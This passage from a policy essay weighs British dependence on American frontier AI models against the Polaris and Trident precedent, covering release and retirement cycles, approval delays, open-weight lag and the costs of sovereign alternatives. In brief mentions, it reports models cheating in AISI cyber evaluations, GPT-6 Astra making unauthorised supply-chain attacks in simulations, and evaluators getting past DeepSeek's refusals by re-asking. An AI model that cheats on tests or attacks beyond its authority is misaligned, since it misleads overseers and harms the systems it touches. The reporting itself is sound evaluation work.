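Joint ownership, as in Belfield's project, would avoid most of these difficulties, because the governments would have rights in the model from the start. But they would have to pay for it. Belfield expected in 2024 that within a decade a frontier training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and that the cluster to run it on would cost about ten times as much. A one-tenth share of the cheapest such cluster would cost $10 billion, roughly three times what Britain paid for its Trident missiles after allowing for inflation.

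## How often a supplied model has to be replaced

Britain would need to replace American model weights much more often than it has replaced American missiles. Polaris served in the Royal Navy from 1968 to 1996, and Trident has served since 1994, so the navy has used two types of missile in nearly sixty years. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to The Next Web, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. At that rate, an agreement that lasted 28 years, as Polaris did, would cover more than 130 versions, though nobody knows whether the rate will hold for even two years.

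### Release dates and retirement dates

OpenAI and Google replace their models about as often. The OpenAI dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a public list of release and shutdown dates. The Google dates come from Google's release notes and Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). The Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest date each model might be retired. That date is exactly a year after release for the Fable models, and the Opus dates are based on the assumption that the same is true for the Opus models.

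| Models | Releases in 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | 5 (9 June), 5.1 (1 September), 5.2 (9 November) | 84, 69 |
| Anthropic's Opus | 4.6 (5 February), 4.7 (16 April), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 July), 5.5 (22 September) | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| OpenAI's leading GPT models | 5.4 (5 March), 5.5 (24 April), 5.6 (9 July), 6 Astra (3 September), 6.2 Astra (17 November) | 50, 76, 56, 75 |
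| Google's Gemini Flash | 3.5 (19 May), 3.6 (21 July), 3.7 (13 August), 3.8 (2 September) | 63, 23, 20 |
| Google's Gemini 4 | Argon (13 October), Carbon (10 November) | 28 |

Safety testing lengthened some of these intervals. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add tests after finding that the model's hacking ability might reach a "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

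Companies seldom say whether a new version has a new base model or only more fine-tuning of the old one. If all three Fable versions share a base, a country that received only the base could have kept it throughout. But it would have missed whatever Anthropic's later fine-tuning added, so it would probably have asked for the newer weights and then had to repeat its own tuning and testing.

Models can also change between releases. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later copy of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first copy. That difference could be chance, but only the later copy completed Cooling Tower. A supply agreement that named only "Mythos Preview" would not have specified which copy Britain received.

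A country that held the weights could keep using an old version, but a hosted customer loses access when the supplier retires the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and Opus 4.1 lasted a year. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

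When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. It is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and the last customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A British team that had tuned GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's servers would lose the tuned model eight days later and would have no standard way to tune a successor.

Google replaces models faster. It offered Gemini 3.7 Flash for 56 days before it began rerouting requests for that model to 3.8 Flash. It will do the same with Argon on 15 December, 63 days after release and with two weeks' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. On 18 September Google said its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began rerouting requests for it on 1 December.

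Rerouting keeps the customer's software running, but on a different model. A ministry that must approve each model before using it might prefer an error message. Customers of Google's enterprise cloud service typically get one when they request a retired model, according to Google's *Model versions*.

A government could try to pay its supplier to keep a model in service for longer. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it has committed to preserving the old weights for the long term. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. If the supplier is willing, keeping an old hosted model running therefore mostly takes money and chips.

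### The time Britain would need to approve each version

Suppose Britain receives each new Fable model on its release date and needs 60 days to tune, test and approve it, using an older model in the meantime. Fable 5 was the newest version for 84 days, so Britain would have run it for 24 of them. Fable 5.1 was the newest for 69 days, so Britain would have run it for 9. If approval takes longer than a version stays the newest, Britain never runs that version while it is the newest.

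The table shows what would change if approval took 20 days, or if Britain skipped Fable 5.1 and waited for 5.2. It covers the 153 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

| Approval time | Versions adopted | Days on the newest version | Age of Fable 5 when Britain replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | All | 33 | 144 days |
| 20 days | All | 113 | 104 days |
| 60 days | Skips 5.1 | 24 | 213 days |
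| 20 days | Skips 5.1 | 64 | 173 days |

If approval is slow, Britain seems to lose little by skipping a version, because it would have had only nine days of Fable 5.1 before 5.2 came out. Skipping also halves the work, but Fable 5 would stay in service until it was seven months old. Faster approval would help far more, more than tripling the time Britain spends on the newest version.

With a 60-day approval process, Britain would have run Opus 4.6 for ten days before a newer version came out. Each of the next three Opus models, and Google's Argon, would no longer have been its company's newest by the time it was approved. Google will also start sending Argon customers' questions to Carbon 25 days before a hosted customer could finish approving it, since a 60-day approval that began on Carbon's release would end on 9 January.

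Early access would help as much as faster testing. If AISI could start work 30 days before each Fable release, Britain would run the newest version for 93 of the 153 days instead of 33. If American agencies kept the model to themselves for the first 25 of those 30 days, the figure would fall to 43. In September, the White House asked to test new models before AISI. That request could have delayed British use of the models as well as British research.

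Sixty days is only an assumption. Tuning need not take long, since the extra pre-training of Singapore's larger v4.8 model ran for about eight days. Testing and approval would take most of the time, and their length would vary enormously with the job. A department might clear a model for summarising letters in a week, while the navy could reasonably take a year over one that directs underwater drones.

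### How far a frozen model falls behind

AISI's cyber tests provide some of the best public evidence on how far a model falls behind newer ones when its weights are frozen. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a test system. It then calculates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

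In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a model frozen for *t* months falls behind by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

If the time horizon of new models doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year. A year after a government froze a model with a 16-minute horizon, new models would be able to complete tasks of about an hour and a half.

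Other estimates give a similar picture. AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months implies a factor of 2.8 a year. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That implies a factor of 4.3, although Lyptus used a 50 per cent success threshold. AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months, or a factor of 7.2, from METR's software engineering tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since performed much better than AISI's February trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

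The same formula can estimate the effect of slow approval. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, Fable 5 would be behind by a factor of about 2 if Britain replaced it after 144 days, and by 2.8 if Britain replaced it after 213 days.

A horizon 5.9 times as long doesn't make a model 5.9 times as useful or as dangerous. The tasks are self-contained exercises, so they give little idea of how a model would do against a real network with people defending it, and they don't cover translation or medical advice. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are too easy to show how far ahead it is.

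AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit the success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The trend is based on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The exact factor is therefore uncertain, but there is good evidence that a year makes a large difference in this field.

XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, made a comparison closer to ordinary work. It found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer software flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months earlier, but Mythos Preview also belongs to a more expensive class of model, so age explains only part of the gap.

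A frozen model would eventually lose its lead over free ones too. A post on AISI's *Blog* reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain could negotiate for an American model, freeze it, and find within a year that anyone could download a better one for cyber work.

### When an old model is good enough

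A frozen model keeps its abilities. A model that translated Russian well in June will translate it just as well the following June, except for words and events that are new since its training. Logan Graham, who leads a testing team at Anthropic, predicted that Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" within a year, but only in comparison with newer models.

Having an older model matters more when the job involves an opponent. If a health service uses a model to summarise referral letters and a better one appears, it misses only the chance to do the work better or more cheaply. But a team defending a government network against attackers with newer models could lose a great deal. Missiles can also fall behind an opponent. Britain developed Chevaline to get Polaris past Moscow's missile defences, and had to maintain Polaris for more than a decade after the US Navy had replaced it.

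The owner of a frozen model can also get more out of it by letting it work longer on each task. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens and thought that even more would probably have improved the results. XBOW often did as well or better, at lower cost, by giving GPT-5.5 more time instead of using Mythos Preview. This makes freezing less of a disadvantage than the horizon figures imply, but a frozen model still falls behind, because AISI found that recent models gain the most from extra tokens. Newer models may also need fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the models get better results on demanding tasks with less output. If so, a government with a fixed number of chips would get less work out of them by keeping an old model.

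Another reason to keep an old model is that a new one may behave worse. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. A ministry that understands its older model well would be right to wait for evidence about the replacement, particularly if the new model can act without supervision.

Automation could shorten the wait, since a team can rerun most of its tuning and tests on each new model with little extra effort. AISI has published two tools that should help. The optstop tool ends a test when the result is precise enough and uses the saved computing where results are less certain. Transect helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did and decide which parts to examine closely.

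People would still have to read some of the records, because a system that only counted passes could approve a model on false results. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Approval in 20 days seems achievable for office work if the tests are ready in advance, but it would be rash for weapons or critical infrastructure, at least for a model that differs much from the last one.

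### A sale or a continuing service

Britain pays for Trident missiles and then relies on the United States to maintain them. Model weights would need less support from the supplier after delivery, but for some work Britain would want a new model within months.

Britain could treat the supply of weights as a sale, and buy a replacement every few years, for translation, document searches and much of the ordinary business of government. For cyber defence and any other work against an opponent with up-to-date models, it would be buying a continuing service, even if the contract were written as a sale. A government would have most reason to seek a special agreement for this second kind of work, so on balance AI supply is closer to a service.

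Holding the weights would therefore protect Britain from a sudden loss but not from a gradual one. An American government that wanted to pressure Britain could leave the delivered copy alone and withhold the next version. If AISI's February estimate still held, the best new models would have twice the British model's time horizon in less than five months. A promise of future models would then be worth more to Britain than the right to keep running old ones, but much harder to enforce.

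## Commercial sale, open weights and the alternatives to privileged supply

Britain can buy most new American models without a promise of supply, because the companies sell them to the public. An ally can also switch between rival American companies or download a slightly older model for free. In 1963, only the US government could supply Polaris, and Britain would have had no missile without the treaty. Today's alternatives lower the value of a special agreement, and of anything Britain might promise in return for one.

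### The gap between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models illustrate what privileged access would add. Each Fable model shares its weights with a Mythos model, so a government with special access to Mythos would get the model that Fable's customers already have, without some of the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.

Those restrictions hardly matter in most work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The rate probably varies widely between users. A security team might trigger the safeguards many times a day, while a civil servant drafting letters might never notice them.

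The cyber safeguards also have side effects. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the software blogger paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own tests of attacks on the model, every successful attack was against the weaker substitute.

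The gap is much wider for finding and exploiting software flaws, and waiting doesn't close it. Axios noted that in less than three months Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards good enough for a Mythos-class model to selling one publicly. But the public version didn't include help with hacking. A country with no special access waited about nine weeks for the model's general ability and could wait indefinitely for its hacking ability.

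The public version is also cheap. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, a fifth less than Fable 5 cost in June. A department would pay $28,000 to summarise a million letters of 2,000 tokens in 300 tokens each, so no treaty could save it much.

Privileged access would be worth far more if it covered models the companies have not released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Outsiders can't measure how far ahead those models are. If American companies began to keep their best models for themselves and their own government, buying on the open market would become a much worse alternative to a treaty.

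### How far behind the open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed ones. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) calculated this figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first closed model on sale that had matched or beaten Kimi's score on an index of general ability. That model was Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's developer published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so any single figure depends heavily on the date of measurement.

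Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI averaged it over the first five months of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag in hacking skills, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it again later.

| What was compared | When (2026) | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December | 93 days |
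| General ability, American open models only (Raschka) | 3 December | 177 days |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skills (Barry) | October | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two figures differ because test scores are uncertain. For the four-month figure, its researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it had the higher score at least 5 per cent of the time. Under the stricter rule that the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

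Open models may lag by more than six months. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Developers of open models seem to tune them harder for well-known public tests, so the models do worse on tests whose questions the developers can't see. A British department would use the models on its own documents, which are more like a private test, so it should probably plan for the longer lag.

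In cyber work, a lag of six or seven months is substantial. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, an open model that far behind can manage tasks only 35 to 40 per cent as long as the best closed models can. It can still do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can download the same model, so a defender who relies on open weights has no head start over them.

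The lag could well grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may slip to as much as nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities distilled from American models. If so, Britain's main fallback, the open models, depends partly on the American models it is supposed to replace, and would improve more slowly if American companies sold less.

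The committee also believes that China gives away weights to make other countries dependent, and that its developers have begun to profit from this. It compares this with the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks. The comparison is only partly right, because a Chinese company could stop publishing new weights, but nobody can raise the price of weights that a user has already downloaded.

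A ministry that refused to run Chinese weights could use Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December and is 84 days further behind than Kimi. Ergo eases Woodward and Rogoyski's worry about American pressure on allies to avoid Chinese models, since Washington can't recall weights that Amazon has already published. Washington could still discourage Amazon from publishing the next version.

### When the supplier quarrels with its own government

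In February 2026 the US military faced losing Anthropic's AI, which it had built into much of its work, and had no adequate substitute, according to techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026). Allies fear being in the same position. In the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the company said that current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government disagreed, but had no independent way to evaluate the model that could have settled the argument.

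The administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. According to Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the label rested on two laws, one on defence supply chains and one on federal information technology. Anthropic sued on 9 March. By June, it was launching Mythos 5 in collaboration with the same government.

Nothing similar could have happened with Polaris. Lockheed built the missiles to the US Navy's orders and had no policy on how anyone might use them. An AI supplier has such a policy, so an ally needs the continued consent of both the company and Washington. Britain could satisfy the American government and still break Anthropic's rules, or the other way round. It could also suffer from a dispute in which it had no part. If the Royal Navy had built a planning system on Anthropic's model before February, it might have found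 that the American forces it sails with were no longer allowed to use that model.

A company in trouble at home has more reason to look after its foreign customers, and its rivals have a reason to try to win those customers. This gives an ally some protection from a dispute over one company's rules, but none from an export order that covers all the companies.

techUK's guest author draws the lesson that Britain should invest in testing, because a country that can't evaluate a model has to take the supplier's word for it. The Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI projects under way, so the need is real. But better testing would only have helped the Pentagon decide who was right about autonomous weapons. It would not have kept the model available.

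Grogan argues that governments should hold open weights, and is right that no supplier can withdraw them. The weak part of the argument is the claim that open models have already reached frontier performance, which conflicts with every measurement in the table above. A government that followed this advice would gain control but give up several months of progress, which is a serious loss in cyber defence.

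### What substitutes do to the bargain

In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), the economist Tera Allas argues that countries almost always have more alternatives than people think. She describes four kinds: a similar product, another way of making the same product, an older technology, and rebuilding the industry at home. If Madagascar stopped exporting vanilla, for example, the world would use synthetic flavouring, which it mostly uses already.

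If Anthropic cut Britain off, users there would have four alternatives. They could switch to OpenAI or Google, which would be fairly painless because the three companies' models are close in capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's best model had tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. Small specialist models could take over some narrow jobs, and people using ordinary software could do others more slowly. Britain could also try to rebuild the lost capability with a national model such as Lumen Sovereign.

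Allas cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of concentrated trade. Alternatives are harder to find for frontier AI. The leading suppliers compete with each other, but they all answer to the same government, and the only other country with models nearly as good is China.

Substitutes reduce what the United States could gain by threatening to withdraw supply, because an ally would lose only the difference between the American model and the next best alternative. When the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, Britain's alternative was a bomber force that was losing credibility. Departments that use AI to summarise letters could now switch to a free model about as good as the best one on sale three months ago, and most would barely notice the change.

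The same logic makes Britain's own promises worth less. Washington might offer an ally privileged models on condition that it gave up building its own frontier AI. Such promises are valuable for nuclear weapons because a country that gives up its programme stays without a bomb, and inspectors can check. But a country that gave up training its own models could still download one that was nearly as good, and so could America's adversaries, so its restraint would do little for American security. Most allies could never have afforded to build frontier AI anyway. Washington would probably care more about a promise to guard American weights closely, or to keep Chinese models out of government networks.

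Widespread commercial use makes a complete cut-off far more damaging than the loss of a weapon. If every American model stopped working, banks, hospitals and software companies would notice the same morning, whereas nobody outside the navy and the government would notice the end of American support for Trident for months. If these models add 1 per cent to Britain's annual output of about £3 trillion, a month without them would cost £2.5 billion, plus the disruption of switching and minus whatever open models could replace.

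Cutting off the public models would also deprive American companies of revenue and give foreign customers a good reason to move to Chinese models, which is what the House committee most wants to prevent. A deliberate and lasting cut-off is therefore unlikely, though the June suspension showed that a short one can happen almost by accident. Withholding Mythos while keeping Fable on sale would harm the United States much less, and a government that depends on special access for its cyber defence is exposed to that kind of pressure.

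### What the alternatives would cost

Britain can reduce this exposure in several ways, the most expensive of which would cost hundreds of times as much as the cheapest. It can keep open-weight models in reserve. It can pursue its existing sovereignty plan, which SC Media UK describes in *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. It could join the multinational partnership that Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Or it could join a much larger effort, on the scale that the policy writer Anton Leicht sets out in *The Moonshot* (2026).

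| Option | Cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights in reserve | Weights free; chips, staff and safeguards extra | A model 3 to 10 months behind, which nobody can withdraw |
| British sovereignty plan | £1.1 billion | More computing in Britain, but no frontier model |
| Multinational partnership | Tens of billions of dollars, shared | A model at or near the frontier, if pooling works |
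| Leicht's project | About $500 billion over four years, shared | A frontier model after about two years, if everything works |

Allas suggests treating sovereignty as insurance and comparing its price with the likelihood and cost of the event it covers. On the rough figures above, the British plan would pay for itself if it prevented about two weeks of a complete cut-off. A one-tenth share of Leicht's project, about £38 billion at $1.30 to the pound, would have to prevent 15 months of complete cut-off to do the same. These comparisons are crude because the smaller plan would replace only part of what Britain lost, and the larger one would leave its members owning a valuable company. Allas also points out that domestic capability can bring knowledge and bargaining power even if a cut-off never happens.

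**Open weights** are the cheapest fallback, and running them can cost less than renting a closed model. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A department would have the extra work of providing its own safeguards, because AISI got round DeepSeek's occasional refusals simply by asking again.

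Abecassis and colleagues argue that defence planning should not rely on open weights, because some licences forbid military use (Meta's bars most military uses of Llama) and because security agencies will press developers to stop publishing open models once they become dangerous enough. This is a good reason not to count on next year's open models, but a weaker objection to keeping today's on a British server under a licence that allows the intended use.

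The British plan puts £750 million of its £1.1 billion into a national supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities. That would give Britain somewhere to run a reserve model, so the plan complements the use of open weights. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that while foreign companies control the most capable models, "you may have operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". His distinction resembles the old one between being able to fire Trident and being able to replace it. Tristan Shortland of the technology company Infinity Group said that sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability.

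**The multinational partnership** has a sound economic argument behind it, because training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, which is more than any one mid-sized country could sustain but manageable for a group. Members would pool their chips, data and researchers in return for guaranteed access and a say in how the models are trained. The memo compares this with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national champions, and finds all three alternatives unacceptable.

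Its evidence on resources is mixed. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure only measures ties to those countries, and many of these researchers may be content to stay in California. The figures on computing are discouraging. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in large clusters, while the United States had 1,079,000.

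After the June suspension, two contributors to the memo, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, returned to the proposal in *Access is Not Safety*. They put Europe's working AI computing at about a tenth of America's and expect a large gap until at least 2030. They place some hope in distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model, so no single site needs enough power for the whole job. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the newest techniques working at the scale of the largest models, and that pooling chips doesn't increase the total number available.

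In his project, Leicht tries to estimate what it would take to match the American companies. He warns that his numbers may be well off and asks readers to trust only their order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other ways to keep voters on side | 80 |
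| Staff, including compensation for the shares they would give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The total is about 350 times the British plan, and around 25 times the blueprint's estimate of the leading cluster's cost in 2028. The blueprint's figures are for hardware and single training runs, while Leicht counts years of experiments, coding agents for the researchers and the political effort of holding a coalition together. His figure is probably the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, while the blueprint's figures are probably more useful for estimating the cost of reaching it once.

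Even this project would at first depend on the United States for Nvidia's chips and coding agents. Leicht proposes that members protect the supply by threatening to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. He calls this highly risky because it would use up the group's strongest leverage. He also doubts that Britain would reliably join. He expects Washington to try to break up the coalition by offering one close ally investment and an exemption from export controls, and he thinks Britain is the most likely to get the offer. That offer might take the form of a Polaris-style agreement on AI.

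Leicht argues against cheaper efforts to stay a few months behind the frontier. He says a follower will be too far behind to help, with nothing visible to copy, if the United States locks down its best models, and that importing them is better value if it doesn't. The argument is strong at those two extremes, but it overlooks the kind of disruption that has happened, a suspension that ended after a few weeks. A slightly older model would have been a good stopgap during that time. Leicht also doesn't expect governments to find $500 billion, and writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen".

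*Locked in*, a November 2026 report by the British think tank IPPR, takes a position between two camps it describes. One would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms available, and the other would build British technology that other countries come to rely on. IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint by itself, even with ambitious reforms. It recommends managing the dependence on American frontier models together with other middle powers, which could become indispensable as a group if each contributed something substantial.

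This option costs less than a rival frontier project and is more ambitious than a reserve of open weights. Its success depends on whether an American government would respond to that kind of leverage. Leicht still considers such deals the best approach for now, but he doubts that economic incentives can bind an administration that acts on short-term domestic concerns. The June order, which took no account of allies, supports that doubt.
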